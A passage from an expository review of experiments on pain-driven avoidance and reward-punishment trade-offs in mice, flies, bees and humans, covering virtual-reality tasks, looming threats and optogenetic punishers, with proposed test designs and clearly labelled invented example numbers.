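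The closest rodent experiment has no virtual scene. In *An open-source platform for head-fixed operant and consummatory behavior*, Gordon-Fennell, Barbakh and colleagues (2023) gave head-fixed mice a small wheel to turn with their forepaws and treated its two halves as two places, each marked by a tone of a different pitch. Whenever a mouse turned the wheel into one half, light activated neurons in its hypothalamus whose activity mice find aversive. Over 20-minute sessions the mice spent less time in the stimulated half, and avoided it more strongly when the stimulation was more frequent. The same eight mice also avoided the stimulated side of an ordinary two-chamber box. The time they spent there did not differ significantly between the two tests (p = 0.085), although a sample this small could miss a real difference. The stimulation stayed on during the test, so the experiment doesn't show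 whether the mice remembered which half was punished.

In a second task, the same kind of stimulation ran continuously, and turning the wheel in the right direction paused it for three seconds. Head-fixed mice learned this in about seven sessions. In a freely moving version, mice did not learn it and responded less than controls. Gordon-Fennell and colleagues suggest that this is because head-fixed mice have fewer other things to try. Head-fixing can therefore also make escape easier to learn, so a head-fixed mouse's escape does not prove that a free mouse would escape too.

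### A virtual conditioned place avoidance test

The recent box experiment in *The role of spinal neurons targeted by corticospinal neurons in central poststroke neuropathic pain* is a good template. Mice with one hind paw left oversensitive by a stroke went through the usual free exploration, pairing and second exploration. On each of the four pairing days, they spent 20 minutes of the afternoon in a dark chamber, where the experimenter pressed a fine filament on the sore paw every five seconds.

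A virtual version with tail shocks could run as follows:

1. Build two virtual arms that open off a short central passage. Give them different shapes, wall patterns and landmarks, and make each wide enough for a mouse to turn round and stay. Use a head holder that rotates.
2. Train the mice to run for water in the central passage only, so that neither arm becomes the better place to drink, and then stop the water. Leave out mice that no longer run, before any punishment begins.
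3. Let each mouse explore both arms for 15 minutes, wearing the tail-coat but receiving no shocks. Record the time and the number of entries in each arm, then choose the arm to punish at random.
4. On the pairing days, start half of the trials in each arm. In the punished arm, shocks begin after a few seconds and repeat until the mouse leaves. In the other arm nothing happens.
5. Give each mouse a yoked partner that runs through its own copy of the arms and receives the same shocks at the same moments. Draw the partner's starting arms separately, so that its shocks fall in both.
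6. The next day, let all the mice explore freely for 15 minutes, again with the tail-coat on and no shocks.

In the box with the filament, the mice could not end the painful touch during pairing, and only their behaviour on the last day mattered. Here the mouse can leave, so the pairing days show whether it escapes the punishment and later leaves in time to avoid it, and the last day tests what it remembers.

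The numbers below are invented to show how the scoring works. For the partners, "punished arm" means the arm where their masters received shocks.

| Invented average per mouse | Masters | Yoked partners |
|---|---|---|
| Time in punished arm, first exploration | 400 s | 390 s |
| Time in punished arm, last exploration | 250 s | 345 s |
| Avoidance score (first minus last) | 150 s | 45 s |
| Entries to punished arm, first exploration | 20 | 20 |
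| Entries to punished arm, last exploration | 9 | 18 |

The masters score 150 seconds. Their partners have no reason to prefer one arm but still score 45, perhaps because the shocks made them less active everywhere. The difference, 105 seconds, is the part that depends on the place and on the mouse's own action. Since each partner's shocks depend on its master's behaviour, the experimenter should subtract the scores pair by pair and treat ten pairs as ten observations, not twenty.

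The number of entries matters as much as the time. The masters' time in the punished arm fell by 37.5%, but their entries fell by 55%, so the average visit grew from 20 seconds to nearly 28. Freezing would lengthen visits, and a frightened mouse could even enter once, freeze for seven minutes and get a negative score. A mouse's first few choices are probably the best single measure, as with the first lap in Krishnan's corridors.

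Replacing the tail shock with a sore paw would bring the test closer to chronic pain, but a mouse with a sore hind paw may hurt whenever it runs on the treadmill, a problem the two-chamber box largely avoids. Because leaving the punished arm would also hurt, the mouse might stay put and seem not to mind the filament. Raising the gain would help by shortening the run. A control group with a sore paw and no filament would also help, by showing how much such mice move between the arms when neither is worse.

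## Threats and punishments with no physical stimulus

The virtual avoidance test above would still use a real tail shock. An experimenter can replace the shock too, either by showing the animal a threat on the display or by making its nerve cells fire without heating, pressing or shocking its body.

### A cliff at the end of the corridor

Judák and colleagues tested whether mice wearing the Moculus headset treat virtual depth as real. Untrained mice ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor that ended at the edge of an abyss. A mouse that kept running past the edge was not harmed, because it was still on the treadmill.

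In the headset, the mice slowed down at the edge of the abyss, and some backed away. When the researchers showed the abyss on one or two ordinary monitors, the mice were more likely to run straight across, and some briefly sped up. The researchers also varied the position of the edge at random while keeping the corridor wall the same length. The mice still stopped only at the edge, so they were not just stopping after a certain distance.

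Judák and colleagues attribute the effect to better depth perception. But the headset also fills more of the visual field and hides the room, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences. Aghajan and colleagues' rats avoided a virtual edge on a wraparound screen, but they had to learn to do so.

Judák and colleagues excluded two of their 17 mice because those two ran slowly and never reached the edge. That is reasonable in a test of depth perception, but in a test of avoidance, a mouse that stays well away from the cliff may be the most frightened. The cliff was also visible when the mice stopped, so they didn't need to remember anything unpleasant.

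### Something dropping from above

A dark shape that grows quickly overhead, called a looming stimulus, looks to a mouse much like an attacking bird. Isaacson and colleagues used looming discs in the startle test that distinguished their headset from a projector. Their mice had never seen a virtual display. The researchers counted a startle when a mouse jumped or kicked with its back arched and its tail tucked in. The startles soon stopped with repetition, as defensive responses to looming had in earlier work with freely walking mice.

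In a second experiment, with cameras inside the headset, five mice saw 15 discs coming from the left, the right and the centre. The mice slowed sharply or walked backwards, their eyes shifted up or down and their pupils widened. The pupils widened less as the session went on (P = 0.007), but the slowing (P = 0.37) and the eye movements (P = 0.24) showed no significant trend. With only five mice, a gradual decline could easily have gone unnoticed. Isaacson and colleagues suggest that the eye movements may partly reflect attempts to move the head and escape.

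The strongest reactions come from a third headset, iMRSIV, which fills a mouse's whole field of view, including the area overhead. In *Full field-of-view virtual reality goggles for mice*, Pinke, Issa and colleagues trained seven mice to run along a virtual track for water, then moved them to a track with a tunnel at each end and open ground between. Once the mice knew this track, a sphere suddenly expanded above them as they crossed the open part.

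All seven mice froze, three of them at once and four after sprinting for several seconds. They took almost four minutes on average to move again, though this varied widely. In the first minute after they started running again, they averaged 11.6 cm a second, compared with 26.7 before the sphere appeared.

Pinke and colleagues ran the same program on a rig with five monitors. The screens did not reach overhead, so the mice could see only the sphere's shadow, which did not make them react. This result does not show that a headset is more convincing than a screen that displays the sphere.

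Four of the iMRSIV mice saw the sphere again on later days, once per session. They froze in all 11 sessions, for 3.6 minutes on average. Isaacson's mice had stopped startling after a few discs, so the time between presentations may matter, although the two groups measured different reactions. An experimenter using looming as a punisher should probably show it once a day rather than many times in a row.

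The sphere also changed the mice's place cells. Many cells with fields near the spot where it had appeared lost those fields or began to fire elsewhere, while cells with fields at the ends of the track changed less. When Pinke and colleagues estimated a mouse's position from its place cells, the average error rose from 23.6 cm before the sphere to 45.9 cm afterwards. Some mice froze in one place while their place cells indicated another. One froze near the exit of the first tunnel while its cells indicated the site of the sphere, 112 cm further on. Another froze in the open while its cells indicated the tunnel at the far end. Pinke and colleagues wonder whether the mice were recalling the threat or thinking of somewhere safe, but these are only a few examples.

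### Alarm is not pain

Mice show these alarm responses to the sight of the sphere and the cliff without training, and the startle, at least, fades when no harm follows. The mice were reacting to the prospect of injury, as a person might duck when a ball flies towards the camera in a film. Neither the sphere nor the cliff activated any pain fibres, so the responses are not evidence of pain.

An experimenter could still use such a threat as a punisher, for example by replacing the tail shock in the two-arm test with the sphere. If the mouse later stayed out of the punished arm, it would have learned to avoid a simulated place because of a simulated event. Pinke's experiment comes close, but it does not show whether the mice became wary of the open stretch in particular or just ran more slowly everywhere.

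Even a clear result would measure only how unpleasant the fright was. The IASP definition of pain does not require an injury, but a fright does not obviously resemble the experience of being injured. To make a simulated punisher that might hurt, experimenters have to stimulate the animal's nerves.

### Making a place unpleasant with light

Optogenetics, the use of light to control nerve cells that carry a light-sensitive protein, can silence cells as well as make them fire. To find out whether an animal likes or dislikes the effect, researchers use a real-time place test. A tracking system follows the animal as it moves between compartments, and the light comes on whenever it enters a particular one. If the animal spends less time there than in the others, the effect is presumably unpleasant. *Two Different Real-Time Place Preference Paradigms Using Optogenetics* (2020) gives a protocol for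 a three-compartment box and a variant for confirming that an effect is aversive. The protocol can also show what the animal has learned about the place.

The light can be switched on and off instantly and leaves nothing behind in the compartment. An animal that lacks the protein can be exposed to the same light in the same place, and if it does not avoid the compartment, the light itself is not aversive.

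Time spent in a compartment can still be misleading, because an animal that runs faster there will spend less time in it even if it never chooses to turn away. In *PiVR*, a study of closed-loop virtual worlds for small animals, adult flies changed their walking speed and thereby avoided light that activated their bitter-sensing neurons.

In the preprint *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) used a version of this test to find which of a fly's body senses can make it avoid a place. They gave the light-sensitive protein to one class of sensory neuron at a time. Activating most of the neurons that sense touch and body position made the flies groom or pause, but not stay away. Activating neurons on the abdomen that respond to damaging heat made the flies jump, run and avoid the lit part of the arena.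 The flies kept avoiding it for at least 30 seconds after the light went off, and this avoidance grew stronger over repeated trials.

### Virtual heat for a head-fixed fly

The closest precedent for a place test with a simulated place and a simulated punisher also comes from flies. In *Visually Guided Behavior and Optogenetically Induced Learning in Head-Fixed Flies*, Haberkern, Basnak and colleagues (2019) tethered fruit flies above a ball that floated on air and surrounded them with a projected landscape of cones and cylinders. They adapted their software from a rodent VR program. The flies could walk up to the objects and around them in any direction.

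Haberkern and colleagues punished flies with what they call "virtual heat". Red light made heat-sensing neurons fire, mainly those in the antennae, without warming the fly. In an ordinary arena, flies with the light-sensitive protein avoided lit areas even when the light was dim. Flies without the protein did not, so the light itself was not unpleasant.

In the first virtual experiment, the landscape contained only cones, and the light grew stronger as a fly approached one. The flies turned away soon after entering a heated zone and spent less time there. They did this even when the cones were invisible, so they could respond to the virtual heat alone. Seeing the cones helped slightly when the light increased gradually. But once the virtual heat stopped, the flies visited the cones as before. Haberkern and colleagues suggest that the flies' strong attraction to prominent objects may have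 overridden anything they had learned.

They therefore gave the flies a choice between two shapes. The second experiment had three stages:

1. The flies explored a landscape of cones and cylinders under weak virtual heat, which was the same everywhere and kept them moving. On average they visited the cylinders more often.
2. For 20 minutes the virtual heat was stronger near the cylinders and weaker near the cones.
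3. The heat was again weak and the same everywhere. The flies now visited the cones more often than the cylinders.

In the last stage the weak heat stayed on but no longer favoured either shape, so the flies must have been using what they had learned. When Haberkern and colleagues moved the hot and cool zones away from the objects, the flies' preference did not shift systematically, so exposure to virtual heat alone does not explain the result.

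In the reverse experiment, with hot cones and cool cylinders, the preference moved in the expected direction, but not significantly. Haberkern and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the first group had learned to avoid cylinders or had only lost a liking for them. Both groups included only flies that visited objects at least five times in each stage, which excluded the flies that explored least.

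The researchers also tried a simulated reward. They activated the sugar-sensing neurons of hungry flies for a fifth of a second near an object. The flies slowed down and searched the area, much as flies do after finding real food. But when the researchers paired one of two shapes with virtual sugar, the flies did not prefer that shape after the sugar stopped. Either the signal lacked something that eating provides, or the two shapes were not different enough.

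Real heat can injure a fly and real sugar makes it less hungry, and either effect could change its behaviour later in the experiment. Virtual heat has the practical advantage of avoiding such injuries. Haberkern and colleagues caution that flies probably experience it differently from real heat, because real heat activates several kinds of sensor at once and the red light activated only some of them.

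### Light on the pain fibres of mice

The mouse experiments used real boxes, but the punisher was the same in principle. In *Remote Optogenetic Activation and Sensitization of Pain Pathways in Freely Moving Mice*, Daou, Tuttle and colleagues (2013) put the light-sensitive protein in sensory neurons that contain a sodium channel typical of pain fibres. They could then activate the animal's pain pathways "without any external noxious stimulus or injury". According to the review *Optogenetic and Chemogenic Control of Pain Signaling*, these mice pulled back and licked their paws, jumped and squeaked under blue light, and they showed this range of reactions because the channel is present in both main classes of slow pain fibre.

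Wang, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Spinal Pathways for Transmitting Reflexive and Affective Dimensions of Nocifensive Behaviors*, activated two classes of nerve fibre separately. They bred some mice with a light-sensitive protein in fibres that contain TRPV1, a receptor for heat and for the burning ingredient of chilli, and others with the protein in fibres that contain a receptor called Mrgprd. They counted lifting, holding or fluttering the paw as reflexes, and licking, guarding, jumping or squeaking as signs of distress. When they shone blue light on a hind paw, both kinds of mouse lifted it, but only the TRPV1 mice also showed marked signs of distress.

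For the place tests, the researchers used a box with two chambers joined by a small hole, each 10 cm square with its own stripe pattern. They measured which chamber a mouse preferred, then shone blue light on its paw in that chamber and yellow light in the other. The real-time test had three consecutive ten-minute phases, before, during and after stimulation. The conditioned test took four days. Mice received the light on the second and third days and explored freely without it on the first and fourth. The TRPV1 mice avoided the blue-light chamber in both tests, while the Mrgprd mice did not avoid it in either.

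This design is biased towards showing avoidance, because a chamber that a mouse happened to prefer on the first day will often be less popular later for no particular reason. The Mrgprd mice are a good control for this, since they went through the same procedure with the same light. They also make it unlikely that the TRPV1 mice were just avoiding a bright or warm beam. *Selective optogenetic activation of NaV1.7–expressing afferents in NaV1.7-ChR2 mice induces nocifensive behavior* summarises earlier studies that found much the same contrast. Activating TRPV1 fibres led to licking and place aversion, while activating Mrgprd fibres made mice withdraw the paw.

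Researchers can also stimulate pain fibres directly, without going through the skin. In *Flexible and Lightweight Devices for Wireless Multi-Color Optogenetic Experiments*, four mice with the light-sensitive protein in their pain fibres had a small wireless blue light on the spinal cord. They spent 392 seconds in the chamber where the light was on and 681 in the other. Four mice without the protein spent slightly more time in the lit chamber (592 seconds against 465), so any warmth from the device did not put them off. The groups were small. An implant of this kind would suit a treadmill, where a beam aimed at a running paw would often miss.

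Nerve signals without an injury can also have lasting effects. In *Reversible neuropathic pain model created by long-term optogenetic nociceptor stimulation* (2025), prolonged light on the pain fibres left mice oversensitive to touch and to light for at least 24 hours. An uninjured paw may therefore still be sore during a test the next day.

### A virtual place with a simulated punisher

The methods needed for a rodent version of Haberkern's experiment already exist. Gordon-Fennell and colleagues' head-fixed mice avoided the half of a wheel where light activated neurons in their hypothalamus. Wang's mice remembered which real chamber had been paired with activation of their TRPV1 fibres. An experimenter could combine the two methods by implanting a light over the spinal cord and using it in place of the tail shock in the two-arm test.

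An implant would have some advantages over a tail shock. It should be harder to notice than the tail-coat once the wound has healed, and mice without the protein could carry the same device. But the experimenter would still need yoked partners.

The experimenter also has to choose which nerve cells to activate. Stimulation deep in the brain depends least on the body, but what the animal finds unpleasant about it is hard to know. Activating neurons in the hypothalamus might produce fear, hunger or nausea. In *A mesocortical glutamatergic pathway modulates neuropathic pain independent of dopamine co-release*, healthy mice avoided a compartment where light silenced one input from the midbrain to the prefrontal cortex. The silencing also made them more sensitive to touch and heat on one hind paw, which links the effect to pain more closely than avoidance alone would. Activating pain fibres is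 better evidence that the animal is avoiding pain, but it requires more of the body to be intact.

### The same signal in a different nervous system

Wang's TRPV1 mice learned to avoid a chamber where no heat, pressure or chemical had touched the paw. If activity in the right nerve fibres is enough to produce this avoidance, the usual painful stimulus is not needed, because it matters only for the signals it sets off.

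But the signals are not enough by themselves. Wang and colleagues cut two of the three branches of the nerve that serves the hind leg in some of the Mrgprd mice. Light on the paw had only made healthy mice lift it, but light on the injured leg's paw caused licking and place avoidance. The researchers traced the change to the spinal cord. In healthy mice, Mrgprd fibres activated only neurons deep in the cord. After the injury, they also activated neurons near its surface that project to the parabrachial nucleus, a relay in the brainstem that contributes to emotional responses to pain. Recordings from slices of spinal cord suggest that inhibition partly blocks the Mrgprd signal on its way to the surface neurons in healthy mice.

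The effect of a signal in the brain also depends on the animal's state. In *A diencephalic circuit in rats for opioid analgesia but not positive reinforcement*, light silenced a pathway below the cortex in rats with an injured nerve and in rats that had undergone only sham surgery. Only the injured rats came to prefer the chamber where this happened, presumably because it relieved their pain. In flies, the effect of a signal also depends on having a brain. When Jones and colleagues removed the flies' heads and activated the same abdominal neurons, the flies kicked and groomed their abdomens but never ran away.

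An experimenter can therefore simulate the input to a pain test without simulating the processing in the spinal cord and brain that makes it unpleasant. In every experiment described here, a living spinal cord and brain did that processing. Stimulating nerves with light also copies an injury imperfectly, since it probably makes many fibres of one kind fire at the same time, while a real injury activates several kinds at different times.

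Wang and colleagues treat aversion as a sign of "real pain". A stricter check would be to test whether silencing the anterior cingulate cortex in TRPV1 mice abolishes the avoidance but leaves the paw lifting, as damage to that region did with formalin.

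## Trading reward against punishment in virtual tasks

In the avoidance tests described so far, little or nothing draws the animal into the punished place, so even a mild dislike of the punisher could keep it out. A trade-off test puts something the animal wants in that place and measures how much of the punisher the animal will accept to get it.

### The indifference point

In the simplest version, an animal accepts an offer when

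V(r, n) > p × C(s)

Here r is the size of the reward and n is how much the animal needs it. V is what the reward is worth to the animal as a result. C is the cost of a punisher of strength s, and p is the probability that the punisher comes. The indifference point is the offer at which the two sides are equal. If the experimenter varies only the probability, the animal reaches it at

p* = V(r, n) / C(s)

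Suppose a mouse can get a drop of water at the end of a virtual corridor, but sometimes gets a puff of air there too.

| | Slightly thirsty mouse | Very thirsty mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the drop | 2 | 6 |
| Cost of a puff | 10 | 10 |
| Indifference point | 20% chance of a puff | 60% chance of a puff |
| Value minus expected cost at a 40% chance | −2 | +2 |
| Share of drops it goes for at a 40% chance | 12% | 88% |

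Animals do not choose perfectly consistently, so the last row gives a probability of accepting. It uses a common rule, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is value minus expected cost, which gives 50% at the indifference point.

Greater thirst raises the indifference point from 20% to 60%, although the puff is just as unpleasant. A larger drop would also raise it. If a double drop were worth 4 to the slightly thirsty mouse, its indifference point would rise to 40%.

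The indifference point shows only how bad the puff is relative to the drop. Doubling the value of every drop and the aversiveness of every puff in the table would leave both indifference points unchanged. A painkiller that halved the puff's aversiveness would also be hard to tell from a drug that doubled the value of water, because either would move the slightly thirsty mouse's indifference point from 20% to 40%. Experimenters therefore need other evidence to tell which has changed.

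Experimenters also have to rule out loss of vigour, because an animal that is slow to take any offer, punished or not, may just be tired or sore. When people picked virtual fruit in an immersive forest, they less often chose fruit that caused a brief pain in the picking hand, whereas steady pressure on the other arm slowed their movements. Mixing in offers with no punisher lets an experimenter see whether an animal has become choosier or only slower.

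### Bright light, sharp floors and heat

The mechanical conflict-avoidance test, which Harte and colleagues introduced for rats in 2016, sets a mouse's dislike of bright light against pressure on its paws. The mouse starts in a brightly lit chamber, and its reward for leaving is relief from the light. To reach a dark chamber with a plain floor, it has to cross a dark middle chamber with blunted pins sticking up from the floor. The experimenter sets the pin height to 0, 2 or 5 mm and times how long the mouse takes to cross.

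Mice with an inflamed paw took longer than they had before the inflammation when the pins stood at 5 mm, but not at the lower settings. An anti-inflammatory painkiller given 90 minutes before the test prevented the delay. In mice with an injured nerve, an opioid and the nerve-pain drug gabapentin each prevented it too. Mice recovering from a broken leg were also slower at 5 mm, but this was not just difficulty walking, because with the pins at 0 mm they were no slower than before the fracture.

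The test varies the pins but usually not the light, so it measures only one side of the trade-off. A mouse with poor eyesight might also stay in the lit chamber because the light bothers it less, and researchers have not systematically tested how much anxiety contributes. In a virtual version, a display could supply the bright light, but it would hardly be a simulated punisher, because real light would reach the mouse's eyes.

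In *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, Gieré, Thevenot and colleagues (2024) let rats stay in a dark compartment while its floor slowly warmed, or escape to a bright one. They recorded the temperature at which each rat first reacted and the temperature at which it left for good, to distinguish detecting the heat from refusing to tolerate it. When they repeated the test an hour later, healthy rats left before the floor became painfully hot, so they were acting on memory. An anti-anxiety drug reduced this early departure, which suggests that fear was partly responsible.

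Rats with an inflamed paw left for good at a higher temperature than healthy rats, although the formula predicts the opposite if inflammation makes heat more unpleasant. Gieré and colleagues suggest that the rats' emotional response to pain had become maladaptive. Alternatively, walking may have hurt, which would have discouraged them from leaving. In either case, a rat that leaves at a higher temperature is not necessarily in less pain.

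### Bumblebees at hot feeders

Researchers also use trade-off tests in debates about which animals are sentient, because the tests require no speech and work in species with very different nervous systems. For example, it takes a stronger electric shock to make hermit crabs leave a preferred kind of shell than a less preferred one.

In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Gibbons, Versace and colleagues gave foraging bees a choice of four feeders. Two always held 40% sugar solution. The other two were a different colour and held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% solution, depending on the group of bees. Each bee first made five to ten trips with all the feeders at room temperature. After a 45-minute break, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held 40% solution to 55 °C and let the bee forage again.

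When all four feeders held 40% solution, the bees took 50% of their feeds from one pair before the researchers heated it and 30% while it was hot. When the other pair held weaker solution, the bees used the 40% pair more in both stages, and the effect was stronger when the 40% pair was hot (P = 0.039). The bees also learned to choose from a distance, as landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on their first trip to 1.09 on their last. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the bees relied on the colours and positions they had learned, so the weighing must have taken place in the brain and not in the sense organs.

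The statistical result is modest. Every bee went through the unheated stage first, so any change that came with more foraging experience would have appeared when the heat did. Bees also still took 30% of their feeds from hot feeders when identical food was available at cool ones, which is a little surprising.

Gibbons and colleagues call the result consistent with a capacity for pain but "not a formal proof". They also cite earlier evidence of trade-offs in the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. Anyone who thinks a trade-off is good evidence of pain has to either accept that worms probably feel pain or explain what the bee experiment adds. The bees' use of learned cues may be one such addition. Learned cues also make the painless final day of place conditioning more informative than a reflex.

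### Head-fixed mice, water and air puffs

The closest rodent evidence comes from tasks without a virtual environment. In *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* (2024), researchers trained thirsty, head-fixed mice to pull a lever for water. Each trial began with one of two tones, and a mouse that pulled the lever after a second sound got 4 microlitres of water. The pull also brought a puff of air near the left eye 90% of the time if the first tone was the risky one, and 10% of the time if it was the safer one. A mouse that did not pull got neither.

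Five mice learned to pull on fewer than half of the risky trials and more than half of the safer ones. This was the standard for moving on to the rest of the experiment, so the difference between the tones is partly a result of selection. The more informative part is the model that the researchers fitted to the choices. Once learning has settled, it reduces to a version of the formula above, in which a mouse tends to pull when

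reward value − (puff cost × puff probability) > value of not pulling

The last term includes the effort the mouse saves. If saved effort were worth 1 unit in the invented example, the indifference points would drop from 20% and 60% to 10% and 50%. The full model, which also had a learning rate and a forgetting rate, was the best fit for all five mice by one statistical criterion and for four of them by another.

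Seven other mice did a version without puffs, in which a pull brought water 90% of the time after one tone and 10% of the time after the other. They also pulled less after the worse tone, but for most of them the best model had no punishment term. Missing water seemed instead to make doing nothing more attractive. These results suggest that withholding a reward, which requires no physical stimulus, would not be a punisher in the same sense as a puff.

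The researchers then silenced neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex by injecting a drug, mostly into a part next to the anterior cingulate. The mice now pulled more often after the risky tone (P = 0.005), although the puff disturbed their pulls as much as before. In the version without puffs, silencing did not significantly change how often they pulled.

This resembles the effect of cingulate damage on place avoidance, which removed avoidance but left reactions to the injury intact. The model supports a different explanation, however. Raising only the reward value reproduced the mice's behaviour better than lowering only the puff cost, which suggests that the silenced mice minded the puffs as much as ever but wanted the water more. A higher reward value should increase pulling equally after both tones, while a lower puff cost should increase it about nine times as much after the risky tone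 as after the safer one. But if mice already pull on most safer trials, pulling can increase little there, so the two explanations would be hard to tell apart, and five mice are a small sample for settling the question.

The formula treats each offer separately, but a pilot experiment suggests that a mouse's willingness to take one offer depends on how the others have gone. In the main experiment, the risky tone came on 20% of trials, so a mouse that always pulled would get a puff on 26% of trials. In the pilot, the risky tone came on 40% of trials, raising that figure to 42%. By the seventh session, the three pilot mice pulled on only 15% of risky trials and 20% of safer ones, even though the safer tone was as safe as in the main experiment. The researchers think the mice had lost motivation for the whole task.

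The air-puff version varied only the risk, but Bloem, Huda and colleagues (2022) varied both risk and reward in *Multiplexed action-outcome representation by striatal striosome-matrix compartments*. Thirteen head-fixed mice turned a wheel left or right, and each direction had its own probability of water and of a puff to the face. The water and puff probabilities changed independently and without warning, each about 20 times a session. The mice adjusted to both kinds of change. A reward without a puff still influenced their choices five trials later, while a puff without a reward had a detectable influence only on the next trial.

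Bloem and colleagues also recorded neurons in the striatum, a region that helps link actions to their outcomes. About 16% of the neurons responded in opposite directions to water and air puffs, as if tracking overall value, while another 15% or so responded to both in the same direction. The mice took both outcomes into account, but these neurons as a group did not combine them into a single value.

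The wheel task shows which side a mouse prefers, but not how much punishment it will accept for a drop of water. To find that out, an experimenter would have to let the mouse either take the drop and risk the punishment or refuse both.

### The missing virtual test

Three PubMed searches found no rodent VR task that varies both the reward and the punisher. Judák and colleagues punished mice in marked virtual zones, but the mice could leave without losing any water. *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations* describes head-fixed mice collecting sugar water in a series of virtual patches, where the drops came at longer and longer intervals, but mentions no punisher.

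Part of the reason may be that fear experiments need to keep reward and punishment apart, whereas a trade-off test needs them in the same place. Krishnan and colleagues, for example, kept water out of the corridor where they gave shocks.

*A Corticothalamic Circuit Trades off Speed for Safety during Decision-Making* describes an experiment on a real track that provides a model for virtual tasks. Mice ran down the 120 cm track to a box at the far end for a drop of sugar water. After four days, the researchers electrified the floor of the box. Over the next five days, they raised the current from 0.05 milliamps to 0.075 and then 0.1, while the drop stayed the same. A mouse that hesitates more on the last day may be responding to the stronger shock or to the number of shocks it has already had.

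A virtual copy could avoid this by presenting offers in random order, with different wall patterns signalling drops of 2, 4 or 8 microlitres and several probabilities of a tail shock, including zero. The experimenter could then plot the share of offers the mouse accepts against the probability of a shock and find the indifference point, where the mouse accepts half the offers, for each drop size. If the mouse is weighing the reward against the risk of shock, this point should rise steadily with drop size.

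Fear would complicate the scoring because frightened mice can freeze. On a running track, the mouse has to move to accept an offer, so freezing would look like refusal. In the virtual patches, mice stood still to stay and ran to leave, so if an experimenter added air puffs to a patch, freezing would look like acceptance. Recording licks would help, because a mouse that stands still without drinking is not collecting its reward. The track should also include a quick way to decline, such as a side arm that leads straight to the next offer, so that the mouse loses little time by refusing.

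### Virtual food and real shocks

Researchers have studied trade-offs between reward and punishment in virtual tasks more with people than with rodents, and have simulated the rewards as well. *Agent-Based Behavioral Modeling of Human Associative Learning* had people search for make-believe gold coins on a screen at the risk of a real electrical stimulus. The search fields covered all four combinations of two or six hidden coins with low or high risk. No one seems to have run this design with rodents in VR.

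The preprint *Navigating the approach-avoidance matrix* describes a version of this trade-off in immersive VR with 242 participants. They foraged in three landscapes (water, forest and desert) that differed in the chance of a real electric stimulus and in how much virtual energy they could collect. Over 24 trials, they had to collect enough energy to survive in the game. They spent more time in the safest landscape, which offered little energy, and moved there faster. The researchers call this a "better safe than sorry" strategy. Participants' stated motives, such as seeking rewards or avoiding threats, matched their behavior, but a standard questionnaire about sensitivity to reward and punishment did not predict it.

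Participants may have been cautious because they were weighing a simulated reward against a real shock. Virtual energy doesn't feed them, so they may care much less about gaining it than about avoiding the shock. But people might be equally cautious with real food, and the experiment had no group that worked for a real reward. The imbalance would be greater in a mouse, which has no reason to care about surviving in a game.

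### Points against lives

Staveland, Oberschulte and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical-limbic circuit dynamics of approach-avoidance conflict in humans*, also removed the shock and used a game based on Pac-Man. The player moved along a corridor towards a ghost, collecting up to five dots worth 10 or 20 points each, and could turn back at any time. The ghost was more likely to attack as the player got closer. If it caught the player, they lost the points from that trial and one of three lives, with a loud sound and an animation. A fifth of the 240 trials had no ghost.

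The 191 people who played online collected an average of 3.83 of the five dots and turned back when the ghost was about 17% of the corridor's length away. They went closer to the ghost when the last dot was a large one. Twenty epilepsy patients, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, played similarly. The game involved no pain, yet both groups made the orderly trade-offs that the formula describes, so a trade-off alone cannot show that an animal is in pain.

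The players had reasons to care about their points. Online participants earned a small cash bonus that rose with their performance. The researchers also told players that a high score required balancing risk against reward, an instruction that mice cannot be given. Most of the online players reported anxiety, stress and suspense. A defender of the trade-off test could therefore reply that it detects unpleasantness in general, not pain specifically. That seems right, which is why the choice of punisher matters.

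The brain recordings complicate the earlier suggestion of silencing the anterior cingulate as a check. In the patients, a slow rhythm was stronger in the anterior cingulate, the hippocampus and other emotion-related regions while they approached the ghost, and weakened once they turned back. If the anterior cingulate is also involved in painless conflicts like this one, silencing it in a mouse might change a trade-off for reasons unrelated to pain. The recordings don't show that the region is necessary for the choice, but an experimenter who silences it should also test a trade-off between reward and only effort or delay.

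The value players place on moving away from a threat in such games also varies. In *The diminishing returns of distance* (Howlett, Simmons and colleagues, 2026), 40 adults foraged on a screen while a wolf hunted them. In the model that best explained their choices, each extra step away from the wolf was worth less than the one before. An experimenter who assumed that every step was worth the same would misplace the indifference point.

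### Why thirst is part of the test

Mice on virtual tracks work for real water because they are thirsty, whereas people will play for points. In *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality*, about 40% of the mice dropped out at the stage when the researchers took the water away.

Thirst also changes within a session. The lever mice drank about 1 ml a day in the task, or some 250 drops, and each drop presumably made the next one worth less. The researchers therefore analysed only the trials before a mouse had earned 60% of its planned water. Otherwise, a mouse's indifference point would fall as it drank, and the experimenter might conclude that the puffs had become more unpleasant.

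Need can strongly affect how animals trade reward against punishment. In *A state-dependent neural circuit resolves approach-avoidance conflict*, by Bodas, Demirci and colleagues (2026), fruit flies had to cross a 75-volt shock zone to reach food. About 70% of flies that had gone without food for 24 hours crossed within five minutes, but few fed flies did. Without the smell of food, the starved flies stayed away like the fed ones, so hunger did not simply make them reckless or numb to shock.

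The same study also challenges the formula, which places need only on the reward side. Bodas and colleagues found a small group of neurons that respond to shock and are necessary for avoiding it. In starved flies that could smell food, these neurons responded less to the shock. Hunger and the smell of food together seem to make the shock count for less as well as the food count for more. If the same is true in mice, C also depends on n, and a thirsty mouse that accepts more puffs may mind each one less.

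An experimenter could also try to simulate thirst. According to the review *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure outside the blood-brain barrier, detect how concentrated the blood is. Activating some of them with light makes an animal drink at once. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice that were not thirsty licked for water 508 times on average when researchers stimulated such neurons, while control mice licked 3 times. An hour of stimulation before the water arrived did not change how much the stimulated mice drank later, so the artificial thirst seems to last only as long as the stimulation.

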